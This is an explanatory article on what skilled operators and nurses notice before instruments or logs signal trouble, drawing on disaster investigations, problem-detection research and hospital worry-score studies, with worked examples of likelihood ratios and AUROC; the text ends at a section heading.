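# What human operators notice that automated logs and metrics never capture

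## What does it mean to notice something the records miss?

People who run complex systems or look after patients sometimes sense trouble before any instrument gives a warning. At first, they often cannot explain what alerted them. Researchers have studied this in hospitals, industrial plants, aircraft and software companies, partly to learn how much to trust these early warnings and whether a machine could give them too.

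In an invented example, a school caretaker walks past the boiler room every morning and glances at the panel by the door, which shows the water temperature and pressure. One Tuesday both readings are normal, no warning light is on, and the boiler's records show nothing unusual. The caretaker stops anyway because something seems off, and after a minute realizes that the circulation pump is humming at a slightly lower note than usual. A heating engineer comes that afternoon and finds a worn bearing.

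### Basic terms

The caretaker is an operator, someone who runs or watches over a working system or a patient's care. Nurses, pilots, plant operators and on-call software engineers are operators too. Temperature and pressure are metrics, which are repeated numerical measurements of a system's state. A log is a stored record of events. Machines write most logs, but staff write some, and a nurse can note things in a chart that no instrument measures.

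An alarm is an automatic alert that fires when a metric crosses a set limit. The process industries define it more strictly in their standards ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682, which exida's *Alarm Management Services, Alarm Rationalization, ANSI/ISA-18.2-2009, EEMUA 191* explains part by part. The alert must be audible or visible, address the operator (not a manager or a maintenance technician), indicate something abnormal, and require a timely response. A limit that only adds a line to a log is not an alarm under this definition, so a system can record a problem without alerting anyone.

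The pump's lower hum is a cue, meaning anything a person perceives and takes as a sign of the system's state. It is also an anomaly, an observation that does not fit what the caretaker expected. The caretaker could tell that something was wrong in the room before being able to say why. This involves tacit knowledge, which a person uses reliably but cannot fully put into words.

That idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who put it most famously as "we can know more than we can tell". His *Tacit Knowing* (1962) starts with cyclists, who keep their balance without knowing how and can go on cycling even with an entirely wrong theory of it. Recognising a face is similar. The British police of the time had a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the result was still only one clue among others. Polanyi argues that people can say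 little about the details because they rely on them to attend to the whole.

Polanyi also drew on an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain syllables. The subjects came to anticipate the shock when one of those syllables appeared, but when questioned, they named the wrong syllables. An operator who gives a correct warning may likewise be mistaken about what prompted it.

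Unease is the sense that something is wrong before the person can name or prove the fault. General practitioners have defined their own version of it. Stolper, Van Royen and colleagues (2009), in *Consensus on gut feelings in general practice*, put draft statements to 27 Dutch and Belgian doctors over four rounds and kept those that at least 70% of the panel clearly agreed with. These statements describe a "sense of alarm" in which the doctor worries about a possible bad outcome despite having found no specific indications, starts to weigh serious explanations, and worries less as the diagnosis becomes clearer.

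The panel rejected a broader definition, under which the doctor cannot express the feeling in specific terms, with agreement never exceeding 42%. The definition combined several claims, so we can't tell from the vote which ones the doctors disagreed with. But there is good reason to distinguish unease from tacit knowledge, since either can occur without the other. A nurse may be uneasy and able to list exactly why, even though nothing on the list amounts to proof, while a cyclist uses tacit knowledge without feeling uneasy. How unease arises in a skilled person is a separate, psychological question.

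### Four ways in which records miss a warning

"The records missed it" can describe at least four different failures.

Sometimes nothing sensed the sign. The school has no microphone in its boiler room, so the hum of the pump never became data.

Sometimes a device senses something, but nobody stores the result where others can use it. In January 2003, foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing; the shuttle later broke up on its way home. One of the crew had filmed the tank as it fell away and sent 35 seconds of the video to the ground, but in that clip the relevant part of the tank had already turned out of view. The official investigation, in a chapter reproduced by the news site Spaceflight Now, concluded that more footage existed and might have confirmed the missing foam, but nobody on the ground asked for it.

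In other cases the data are stored but nobody combines them. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005 killed 15 people after a tower overfilled during start-up. The control system had readings for liquid entering the unit and product leaving it. The US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) states that the system displayed these readings on separate screens and did not calculate the balance between them. For three hours the operators did not recognise that liquid was going in and none was coming out.

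Finally, a person may know something and not report it. Six days after Columbia's launch, Rodney Rocha, a NASA structural engineer, drafted a memo saying that the decision not to seek outside pictures of the wing was wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". Spaceflight Now reported that Rocha discussed the memo with colleagues but never emailed it to the people on its distribution list. The Los Angeles Times' *E-Mail to Columbia Discounted Danger* attributes this to "a moment of caution".

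But Rocha had emailed a request for such pictures only the day before, and shuttle managers ended the effort to get them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blamed, among other things, organisational barriers that blocked safety information and stifled differences of professional opinion. A missing report may therefore reflect problems with escalation (passing a concern to someone with the authority to act on it) as much as the choice of the person who held back.

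Of these failures, only the unsensed sign needs a new sensor. Unstored footage needs storage and someone to request it. People with unreported worries need a way to raise them with someone who won't punish them for it. Uncombined data need a calculation, and the one that Texas City lacked was already known. In 1997, eight years before the Texas City explosion, the British safety regulator reacted to a 1994 explosion at a plant in Milford Haven, Wales, by recommending that control systems show operators a summary of the balance between inflow and outflow where appropriate. Hospitals have tried something similar with alarms. *Correlating data from different sensors to increase the positive predictive value* (Bitan, O'Connor and colleagues, 2012) describes bedside monitors programmed to check several existing sensors against each other, imitating the way staff tell a real signal from a loose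 wire.

Records can also be wrong, which is a different problem from being incomplete. Sixteen minutes before the Texas City explosion, the display showed 7.9 feet of liquid in the tower when the actual level was 158 feet. That reading would have reassured anyone who relied on it alone, but comparing the flows into and out of the tower would have pointed to the imbalance.

"Never captured" often means "not captured so far". Knowledge is tacit when a person can't put it into words, but an instrument may still be able to record it. Polanyi accepted this. Filming and analysing a skilled movement can identify some of its parts, and people can observe the shock syllables once someone points them out. In one of Polanyi's own examples, Hefferline and colleagues showed that people can learn to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel. The experimenters could follow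 the twitch, which the people making it didn't notice, only by recording the muscle's electrical currents and amplifying them a million times.

Polanyi cautioned that such analysis is always incomplete, since nobody acquires a skill by learning its fragments one at a time. This is a fair objection to the idea that a microphone would replace the caretaker. A microphone would capture the hum, but it takes a good deal more to know that the note is wrong for this pump on a mild morning with the heating turned low. It is much less clear how much of that knowledge anyone can write down or train into a program.

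### How to measure a warning

Remembered cases are poor evidence that operators notice what the records miss, because people forget the mornings when they stopped at the door and the pump was fine. A fair test has to count those mornings as well as the ones when the pump was failing.

Suppose an operator works 1,020 shifts. A fault develops in 20 of them, and the other 1,000 are quiet. The operator feels uneasy before 10 of the 20 faults and on 50 of the quiet shifts.

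A warning's sensitivity is the share of real trouble it catches, here 10 out of 20, or 50%. A false alarm is a warning that no trouble follows, and there are 50 of those, on 5% of the quiet shifts. Dividing 50% by 5% gives a likelihood ratio of 10. Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh (2019), in *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation*, explain this ratio as the number of times more likely a given test result is in people with a disease than in people without it. For an operator, it is how many times more often the unease appears when trouble is coming than when it is not.

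The ratio shows how far a warning should shift the estimated odds of a fault. Before the operator says anything, those odds are 20 to 1,000, or 1 to 50. Multiplying them by the ratio of 10 gives 10 to 50, or 1 to 5, which is a probability of one in six. Counting gives the same answer, because the operator was uneasy 60 times and right in 10 of those cases.

Faults are so rare that this probability stays low even for a sign that is ten times as common before trouble, which surprises many people. Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh give the example of a blood sugar test with a likelihood ratio of 12. In a population where one person in ten has diabetes, a positive result raises the probability to 57%. *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* (Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues, 2015) describes an 18-year-old blood donor whose HIV test came back positive. The test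 had a likelihood ratio of 200, but only about 2 in 10,000 women like her had the virus, so her chance of having it was still only around 4%.

Unease in real operators can be analyzed in the same way. In *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value*, a general practitioner's sense of alarm raised the probability of a new diagnosis of cancer or another serious disease within two months from 4.6% to 12.3%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 3.

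"False alarm rate" can mean the share of quiet shifts on which an operator raises a false alarm, or the share of warnings that are false. For the invented operator, the first is 5% and the second is 83%, so a reader needs to know which one a figure refers to. The 83% is comparable to the rate for some automated alarms. Fernandes, Miles and Lucena (2020) note in *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* that studies have found 80% to 99% of alarms in hospital units to be false or clinically insignificant. Whether one real fault in six warnings is good enough depends on how much time and effort a check takes. Romero-Brufau and colleagues argue that a hospital can accept a warning that is usually wrong if the check is brief and the outcome it might prevent is severe.

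Some warnings come as a score rather than a yes or no, such as an operator's rating of their worry from 0 to 10 on every shift. The usual summary for these is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen shift with a fault has a higher rating than a randomly chosen quiet shift, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. If two shifts with faults got ratings of 8 and 4, and five quiet shifts got 1, 2, 2, 3 and 6, the shift with the fault has the higher rating in nine of the ten possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.9.

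An AUROC, like a likelihood ratio, doesn't account for how rare trouble is, and it averages over cut-off points that no one would use in practice. Romero-Brufau and colleagues show why this matters with two made-up scores for hospital patients. The first has the better AUROC, 0.93 against 0.88. At a workable cut-off, it catches 85% of deteriorating patients but produces 16 calls a day for every 100 patients, and only about one call in nine is real. The second catches 70% with six calls a day, and about one in three is real. Staff on a busy ward might well prefer the second. The researchers recommend reporting sensitivity together with a measure of workload, such as the share of warnings that prove correct, which is a sensible standard for human unease as well as for software.

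### Three questions

The caretaker reads the panel and also stands in the room, but an AI agent may have only the panel. An AI agent here is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines the term more widely, as any AI that makes plans, handles tasks with several steps and uncertain outcomes, and acts on its surroundings "with little to no human oversight". It reports that agent deployment rose sharply in 2025 and that the momentum continued into early 2026.

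The evidence on what skilled people notice that logs and metrics leave out, and on how often they are right, is uneven across occupations. Some of the best concerns nurses, because researchers have compared nurses' worry about their patients with what later happened to those patients.

An agent that takes over an operator's work at a command line cannot hear a pump. It may also have advantages, since a program can compare inflow with outflow all night without tiring. The operator at the Texas City control board was on a 29th consecutive day of 12-hour shifts, and the investigators thought fatigue had probably contributed to the disaster.

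To make up for the loss, engineers might train an agent to say that something seems wrong before it can prove a fault. Or they might add a monitor, a person or program that watches the agent's actions, text or internal activity for signs of trouble. Leading AI developers increasingly use AI for this monitoring too, and Bengio and colleagues warn that human operators may then struggle to understand and verify the oversight.

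## How does a skilled person sense trouble, and when is the sense right?

One explanation of unease comes from Cowan, who proposed in 1986 that people recognise problems in stages. Small discrepancies between what a person observes and what the person wants build up unnoticed until they pass a threshold. The person then notices them and decides whether they amount to a problem. On this view, small oddities had been building up for weeks before the caretaker stopped at the boiler room, and that morning they passed the threshold.

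Cowan did not test the model against real events. In *Problem detection*, Klein, Pliske and colleagues (2004) compared it with more than 1,000 accounts of difficult incidents from interviews with nurses, fire commanders, naval officers, weather forecasters and others. They concluded that the model skips the hard part, which is recognizing that something is a discrepancy before adding it to others. Whether people recognize one depends on what they know and what they are looking for.

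### Two nurses and one baby

Their main example comes from a neonatal intensive care unit, where an experienced nurse was supervising a trainee who had nearly finished her orientation. Late in a shift, the experienced nurse walked past an incubator and the baby caught her eye. His colour was off, his skin was mottled and his belly was slightly rounded. She looked at the chart and saw that his temperature was unstable. His heel was still bleeding from being pricked for a blood sample several minutes earlier. When she asked the trainee how the baby was doing, the trainee said he seemed kind of sleepy.

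The experienced nurse recognised the pattern of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and went straight to a doctor. The doctor started antibiotics and ordered cultures to look for an infection.

The trainee had most of the same facts. She had noticed the baby's temperature, which had dropped at each of four readings, and had turned up the heat in the incubator, a reasonable response to a cold baby. Klein and colleagues think she could probably also have told mottled skin from normal skin. But she lacked a second explanation that would account for the low temperature, the bleeding and the sleepiness together.

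The trainee's supervisor, an experienced nurse, was worried after one glance at the baby and found most of the other signs because she was already worried. Her unease was not a simple count of discrepancies. If it had been, the trainee should have felt it first, because she was looking after the baby and had more time to collect them. Klein and colleagues argue that the supervisor realised the baby might be in trouble in the same act as seeing the mottled skin, rather than working out afterwards what it implied.

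They describe this as reframing. A frame is the story a person uses to make sense of a situation, and it determines which facts seem to matter. Someone who thinks "this baby is getting cold" would respond to a falling temperature by adding heat, while someone who thinks "this baby is getting sick" would see the same four readings as a warning. *From beginner to expert*, an interview and observation study of critical care nurses, similarly concluded that nurses at different levels of skill notice and respond to different things.

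Cowan's account could still hold if the experienced nurse was adding up discrepancies but weighting them better. If years of practice had taught her to weight mottled skin very heavily, one glance could take her past the threshold. The neonatal case can't rule this out, but it does show that she would have had to learn the weights from experience, so most of the explanation would lie in how she learned them.

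Klein and colleagues accept that small discrepancies sometimes add up until a person begins to doubt their view of events. But they predict that someone who has explained away the first few will become more attached to the original story, hold on to it until the evidence is overwhelming, and then abandon it all at once. They leave this prediction for others to test. They report that none of their cases fitted Cowan's model, but they had mostly picked cases with subtle cues, where simply counting discrepancies was most likely to fail. We therefore can't tell from their collection how often ordinary accumulation happens.

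### What experience adds

Cowan compared what people observe with what they want, but Klein and colleagues think the comparison that matters is with what people expect. In one of their naval examples, the commander of an American cruiser during the 1991 Gulf War received a report that Iraqi forces had fired an Exocet, an anti-ship missile, in the ship's general direction. The commander prepared the crew to defend the ship, but noticed that no other ship in the area was sending messages about a missile. Other ships should have detected a real missile and alerted everyone else. The commander kept up the defences but turned to other matters, which was the right call because there was no missile.

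The cue was the radio's silence. A quiet radio isn't bad in itself, and a log of incoming messages would have had no entry for it. Only someone who knew what the radio should have sounded like could recognize the silence as evidence.

Experience also includes knowing how instruments fail. In another case from the neonatal unit, a large newborn was pale, sweating and shaky, and a nurse suspected low blood sugar. A test strip put the level between 45 and 90, above the critical limit of 45. The nurse repeated the test several times but did not believe the results. She wondered whether the strips were faulty or whether she had rinsed them with water of the wrong temperature. Eventually she asked a visiting laboratory worker to run a proper test, which gave a level of 25.

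The nurse turned out to be right, but she was explaining away data that contradicted her, and experts can do the same when they are wrong. Klein and colleagues suggest that experts may be especially prone to it because they know more ways a reading could mislead. They cite studies of nuclear plants and steel mills in which operators formed an assessment that was reasonable at the time, then clung to it as the evidence changed. The people who spotted the problem were often newcomers, who had arrived after the later evidence and had no earlier assessment to defend. Holding on to an assessment in this way probably feels much the same to the operator whether or not it is justified.

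Knowledge also helps little unless the person is looking for trouble. In half of the neonatal incidents, the nurses were already alert, which helped them see what early cues meant. Klein and colleagues call this a person's stance. Skilled weather forecasters similarly start work by looking for the "problem of the day", the unsettled part of the weather that will need watching.

Unease may help direct attention. In a 1997 experiment by Bechara and colleagues, healthy people showed bodily signs of anxiety in risky situations before they were aware of the risk. People with brain damage who lacked these reactions were much worse at detecting the risk and responding to it. Klein and colleagues take this to mean that anxiety can prompt people to question their understanding of a situation. They add that people who are already anxious may find it harder to detect a problem.

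### How researchers get at knowledge that people can't describe

Most of these accounts come from an interview technique called the critical decision method. The interviewer asks the person to briefly outline one challenging incident they lived through, and the two then go back over it to build a timeline. On a further pass, they identify the main judgements and decisions and the information available for each. The interviewer finishes with hypothetical questions, such as whether the nurse would have acted differently if the temperature had been steady.

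The interviewer asks people what information they remember using and avoids asking why they made a judgement, because people are poor at explaining their own judgements, much as the subjects in the shock experiment named the wrong syllables. A nurse who can't say how she recognises sepsis may still remember that the heel was bleeding.

Even so, memory distorts, and people easily tidy up an incident that ended dramatically when they retell it. Klein and colleagues therefore treat the results as a source of hypotheses rather than as accurate accounts of what happened, and they didn't count how often different kinds of cue appeared. The neonatal case shows why this caution is sensible. It comes entirely from the nurse who turned out to be the more perceptive of the two, and the trainee might have told it differently. The published account also gives no result for the cultures.

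The method has nonetheless produced specific, checkable claims. The neonatal case comes from a project in which Crandall's team interviewed 19 nurses, and Crandall and Getchell-Reiter described the findings in 1993. The nurses could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not explain how. When asked about particular incidents, they described a range of cues and patterns. Some of these had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

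Some of these signs were missing from the textbooks, which supports the claim that operators know things nobody has recorded. A nurse who reasoned from adult patients would have got a few of them backwards. The nurses could describe what they knew once someone asked in the right way. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that Crandall and a colleague later confirmed the findings with nurses at a different hospital and turned them into a training programme for new staff, which spread widely.

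Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, did similar work on necrotizing enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease of newborns, and again drew out knowledge that nursing texts of the time did not contain. There is little other research of this kind in nursing. *The Critical Decision Method in Uncovering the Cognitive Work of Nursing* describes a literature search that found 11 articles using the method, from only eight separate studies.

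Agreement between two hospitals makes it less likely that the cues were just an unproven belief shared within one unit, but it does not show how often a baby with those cues is actually infected.

### The hunches nobody tells

An interviewer who asks nurses about a challenging case will mostly hear about babies who fell ill, because nurses tend to forget worries that came to nothing, just as the caretaker forgets needless stops at the boiler room. The result is selection bias, in which the way cases reach the researcher makes them unrepresentative, so the collection can mislead even if every story is accurate.

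Two invented neonatal units each have 2,000 nursing shifts. On each shift, a nurse cares for one infant, and after 40 of the shifts the infant falls ill. Nurses in the jumpy unit worry often, while those in the calm unit seldom do.

| | Infant fell ill | Infant stayed well |
|---|---|---|
| **Jumpy unit:** nurse uneasy | 12 | 588 |
| **Jumpy unit:** nurse not uneasy | 28 | 1,372 |
| **Calm unit:** nurse uneasy | 12 | 49 |
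| **Calm unit:** nurse not uneasy | 28 | 1,911 |

Nurses in both units can tell an interviewer the same 12 true stories about a nurse who was worried before an infant fell ill. In the jumpy unit, however, nurses were uneasy before 30% of the illnesses (12 of 40) and also on 30% of the shifts when the infant stayed well (588 of 1,960). The likelihood ratio is 1, so their unease doesn't help predict illness. When one of them is worried, the chance of illness is 12 in 600, or 2%, the same as for any infant in the unit.

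In the calm unit, nurses were uneasy before 30% of the illnesses but on only 2.5% of the other shifts, a ratio of 12. About one in five of their worries came before a real illness. A hospital manager would want to listen to these nurses, but a reader of the 12 stories could not have distinguished them from their more easily worried colleagues.

Asking about illnesses that took the staff by surprise would help fill in the 28 misses, and Klein and colleagues did look at failures to detect a problem as well as successes. But the two units differ only in their figures for infants who stayed well, which staff can hardly recall months later. A thousand accounts gathered this way would have the same gap as twelve. The remedy is to have people record their worry before anyone knows the outcome, as the hospital studies of nurses' worry have done.

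Hindsight can make this problem worse by adding to the 12. After an infant falls ill, a nurse may remember a passing doubt as a definite warning, and so may colleagues.

### Where intuition can be trusted

Without such records, we can still ask whether a person could have learned to be right. Kahneman and Klein both took up this question. Klein had spent much of his career studying successful experts, while Kahneman had spent much of his on experiments in which intuitive judgement went wrong. They expected to disagree on many points but mostly didn't.

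Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein adopt Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue in the situation brings back a memory, and the memory supplies the answer. A nurse senses that an infant is ill in the same way that someone sees that a friend is tired. Skilled intuition therefore has two requirements. The environment must be regular enough to contain cues that predict what happens next, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

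Kahneman and Klein think that sick infants and burning buildings meet the first requirement reasonably well, since both probably give early signs of what is coming. Share prices don't meet it, because a price would already reflect any public information that reliably predicted it. A situation can be regular and still uncertain. Poker players lose plenty of well-judged bets, but the odds are stable and players can learn them.

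Feedback can fail even where the environment is regular. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing hands between patients, and so infected them. The hunches kept coming true, which gave the physician reason to grow more confident.

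Operators face milder versions of this. If an infant stays well after a nurse raises a concern and a doctor gives antibiotics, the nurse may never find out whether there was an infection. Rare faults are also hard to learn to recognize. An operator who sees hundreds of minor upsets a year can learn what usually comes before them, but may never have seen a failure that destroys a plant. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters whose years of ordinary fires had not prepared them for one in a skyscraper whose structural supports had lost their heat shielding.

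The same person may have excellent intuitions about one part of a job and poor ones about another. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the norm. In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau sorted occupations by whether their experts performed well or badly, and nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. "Can we trust experienced nurses?" is therefore too broad a question to answer. It is better to ask whether we can trust a nurse's sense of a particular danger, in a kind of patient the nurse has seen many times and whose outcomes the nurse has learned.

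People are not very good at telling their good intuitions from their bad ones. As a young man, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt strongly that he could see how each would turn out. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but the feeling remained just as strong. Confidence often depends on how consistent the available information is, which is a poor guide to its quality. Kahneman and Klein think real experts are good at noticing when a situation doesn't fit the usual pattern. That skill doesn't carry over to judging which of their own hunches to believe. An operator who is certain something is wrong may therefore deserve no more attention than one who reports a concern and adds that it's probably nothing.

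Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions emerges only under specifiable conditions such as these. Meeting the conditions allows skill to develop but does not prove that it has. The nurses in both invented units could have had the same years of practice.

### Experts against formulas

A harder test is to give an expert and a formula the same cases and compare their predictions with what happened. Psychologists have run such contests for about a century. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes an early one, in which the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 1,000 men who came before the Illinois parole board in the 1920s. He listed 21 factors, such as age and whether the man had held a job, scored each one 0 or 1, and added up the scores.

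Two prison psychiatrists judged the same men. Their predictions that a man would keep to his parole were right 85% and 80% of the time, against 86% for the formula. Their predictions of a violation were right 30% and 51% of the time, against 51% for the formula. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the formula gave a prediction for every man.

The psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 such comparisons in a 1954 book and found that the statistical predictions were more accurate in almost every case. Grove, Zald and colleagues later combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000). On average, formulas and other mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate than experts. Kahneman and Klein counted 63 of these studies in which the mechanical method was better, 65 in which the two were about equal, and 8 in which the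 expert was better. Recht reports a 2006 meta-analysis of 48 predictions, in which 52% favoured the statistical method and 10% the expert.

Human inconsistency accounts for much of this. People who see the same case twice often reach different conclusions, while a formula always gives the same answer. In a 1970 study by Goldberg, 29 clinicians used personality test profiles to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgements to copy how that clinician weighed the test scores, then tested both on new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians.

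Recht adds that the way researchers score these contests nearly guarantees the outcome. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical records and 70 of them will keep to their parole. A rule that predicts success for all of them is right 70 times. An assessor who can't tell them apart, and marks 70 as safe and 30 as risky, can expect to be right on 49 of the first group and 9 of the second, or 58 in total. As long as the future resembles the past and only the average counts, an assessor can beat the best rule only by knowing something the records leave out.

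In many of Meehl's studies, the formula used only part of the information the clinicians had, yet it still predicted more accurately than they did. A person at the bedside therefore does not necessarily predict better than a score just because the person can see more. Extra information helps only if it is predictive and the person uses it consistently.

Kahneman and Klein draw a narrower lesson from the results. Most of the tasks were noisy or very complex, including predictions of suicide attempts, job turnover and the length of psychiatric hospital stays. The formulas were often wrong too, but less often than the experts, because they used weak cues consistently. The studies did not show experts missing a strong, obvious cue that the formula had picked up. Formulas also do better in highly predictable work, where people err mainly through occasional lapses of attention. Kahneman and Klein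 still want people to supervise the formulas, though they note that supervising makes people less vigilant.

These contests also differ from the neonatal case in that someone has already decided what to predict, what the possible answers are and which data to use. The experienced nurse first had to notice that there was a question to ask about this baby. Meehl himself thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions.

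But an automated alert could have caught part of what the nurse noticed. The four temperatures were on the chart, and a rule that flags several falls in a row would have caught them however the trainee interpreted them, though it might also have flagged many healthy babies. Someone still had to look at the baby to see the mottled skin, the rounded belly and the bleeding heel.

### The broken leg

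Meehl knew that experts sometimes have a decisive fact that a formula leaves out. In his example, a statistical table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday the professor has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this will be right to ignore the table and cut the estimate to nearly zero.

Rare events like the broken leg can't always be added to the formula. Kahneman and Klein point out that building a good formula takes a body of similar cases, confidence that the list of variables is adequate, and conditions that won't soon change. A rare event has few similar cases, and there are many different rare events. Meehl accepted that a clinician's brain is capable of "noticing the unusual" in a way that the statistical methods of the time were not.

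He insisted, however, on scoring those guesses like any others, by counting successes and failures. Such guesses can lower accuracy. Suppose the professor's friend predicts 100 Fridays, and the professor stays at home on 10 of them. Always predicting a cinema trip, as the table does, is right 90 times. Now suppose the friend predicts a night in on 10 Fridays, each time for some special reason. If all 10 reasons are as good as a broken leg, the friend gets all 100 right. If only 3 are, the friend is right on those 3 Fridays and on 83 of the other 90, for a total of 86, which is 4 fewer than the table. The friend beats the table only if more than half of these exceptions are right.

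Unease would rarely pass that test, since even in the calm unit four out of five worries were false alarms. But a worried nurse can usually ask for a blood test instead of making a final prediction. If the nurses in that unit did so whenever they felt uneasy, they would test 61 infants, 12 of whom were about to fall ill. Contests between experts and formulas mostly count correct predictions, so they leave out the benefit of testing those 12.

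## What do nurses and doctors notice before the vital signs change?

Nurses on an ordinary hospital ward regularly measure each patient's vital signs, such as heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and temperature. Many hospitals combine these into an early warning score. When the score is high, staff are expected to call a rapid response team, clinicians who specialise in patients who are suddenly getting worse. In some hospitals, a nurse can also call the team simply because they are worried about a patient.

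*Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 18 studies to find out what this worry consists of. The studies contained 170 descriptions of what had alarmed nurses. The reviewers merged those that meant the same thing, leaving 37 signs, which they sorted into ten groups.

| Group | Examples | Studies reporting it (of 18) |
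|---|---|---|
| Breathing | Noisy breathing, unable to speak in full sentences | 9 |
| Circulation | Paler than usual, clammy, cold feet | 9 |
| Temperature | Fever, shivering fits | 3 |
| Mental state | Drowsy, confused, talking less | 9 |
| Agitation | Restless, pressing the buzzer more often | 10 |
| Pain | New or increasing pain | 8 |
| Unexpected course | Not eating, not recovering as expected | 7 |
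| Patient's own report | Feeling unwell, a feeling of impending doom | 2 |
| Nurse's impression | A look in the eyes, not the patient's normal face | 11 |
| Knowing without a reason | Gut feeling, "cannot put a finger on it" | 11 |

Several of these are vital signs or close to them. Some nurses worried about a breathing rate that was only a little higher than the day before. An early warning score applies the same fixed limits to every patient, so it would ignore a small rise within them, but a nurse can compare the patient's condition with the day before. *What factors influence ward nurses’ recognition of and response to patient deterioration?* (Massey, Chaboyer and Anderson, 2016) reviewed 17 studies and likewise found that "knowing the patient" helps nurses recognise a decline. Nurses in one of those studies said they knew their patients partly through the family.

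Thirteen of the studies in Douw's review used interviews and similar methods, while the other five analysed hospitals' rapid response calls. The last three groups in the table appeared only in the first thirteen. Someone who read only the call records would conclude that nurses worry about breathlessness, chest pain and confusion, but not about a look in a patient's eyes. The call forms may have had no place to record a reason like that, or nurses may have given a different reason that they expected a doctor to accept. Massey and colleagues describe a British study of 44 hospital staff who used vital signs to "package" a patient's decline and make it credible to others.

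Seven of the 18 studies reported that nurses were worried before the vital signs worsened. This is the most important claim about nurses' worry, and in 2015 the evidence for it was weak. Most of the research was retrospective, so it had the same selection problem as the neonatal sepsis case. Worry was the main subject of only five studies, and Douw and colleagues rated just one of the five quantitative studies as high quality. They called for a study in which nurses recorded their worry as it arose.

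### Listed signs and overall worry

Douw's group then ran such a study on three surgical wards of a 500-bed teaching hospital. They turned the review into a checklist, the Dutch-Early-Nurse-Worry-Indicator-Score (DENWIS). *Predicting patient deterioration by nurse intuition*, a commentary on a similar scale, lists all nine DENWIS items, which match the first nine groups in the table and leave out "knowing without a reason". Nurses completed the checklist once per shift and whenever they became worried, and they rated their overall worry separately. Of 3,522 patients, 102 (2.9%) died unexpectedly or had an unplanned move to intensive care or a high-dependency unit.

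Worry alone predicted these outcomes with an AUROC of 0.81. The AUROC was 0.85 for the nine listed signs and 0.86 for the early warning score, which uses only vital signs. Combining the listed signs with worry gave 0.87, and adding the early warning score raised it to 0.91.

The nurses' observations clearly added information that the vital signs lacked, and a hospital can use both. If it could use only one, it would do slightly better with the vital signs than with the nurse's worry.

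The listed signs also predicted better than the feeling did, and adding the feeling to them raised the AUROC by only 0.02. So most of what was useful in the nurses' worry could be written as a checklist, much as Goldberg's formulas reproduced clinicians' judgements and then outperformed them. The weights in the DENWIS model came from patients at one hospital, so the figures may be lower elsewhere.

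### The Mayo Clinic's worry score

Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign?*, asked nurses to rate only how worried they were that a patient was deteriorating. About 150 staff from two medical and two surgical units at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital, helped design the scale, which ran from 0 to 4. A score of 0 or 1 meant that the nurse did not think the patient was deteriorating, and scores of 2 to 4 meant increasing worry that the patient was. Nurses scored each patient on a paper form at the start of a shift and again if their worry changed. They returned 93% of the expected forms, covering 31,159 patient-shifts (one patient for one shift of about eight hours).

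High scores were rare. Nurses gave a 3 or 4 at the start of only 82 patient-shifts, but raised a score to that level 405 times during a shift. Asking nurses once a shift would therefore have missed most of their serious worries. Extra forms take time to fill in, and a system called CONCERN tries to avoid them by inferring worry from how nurses fill in ordinary charts.

The researchers counted every score of 3 or 4 as a suspected deterioration, along with any score of 2 where the nurse had asked someone to come to the bedside. This gave 492 cases. Three reviewers who had never met the patient and did not know the nurse's score examined each case. In 380 cases, or 77%, at least two of the three agreed that the patient had been deteriorating significantly and would have benefited from a doctor's visit. The reviewers confirmed 68% of the suspicions of nurses with less than a year's experience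 and 79% of those of more experienced nurses.

The 77% doesn't measure how many deteriorating patients the nurses overlooked, because the reviewers examined only patients a nurse had worried about. The reviewers also had access to the whole medical record, including what happened afterwards, which may have made some worries seem more justified than they were.

A second nurse independently scored the patient on 611 of the patient-shifts, and the two nurses agreed 93% of the time on whether the patient was deteriorating. But nurses answered "no" for about 98% of patients at the start of a shift, and two nurses who answered "no" at random 98% of the time would agree about 96% of the time. The 93% would be better evidence that nurses judge patients consistently if the 611 patient-shifts included an unusually large number of sick patients.

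### Why a strong sign is usually wrong about intensive care

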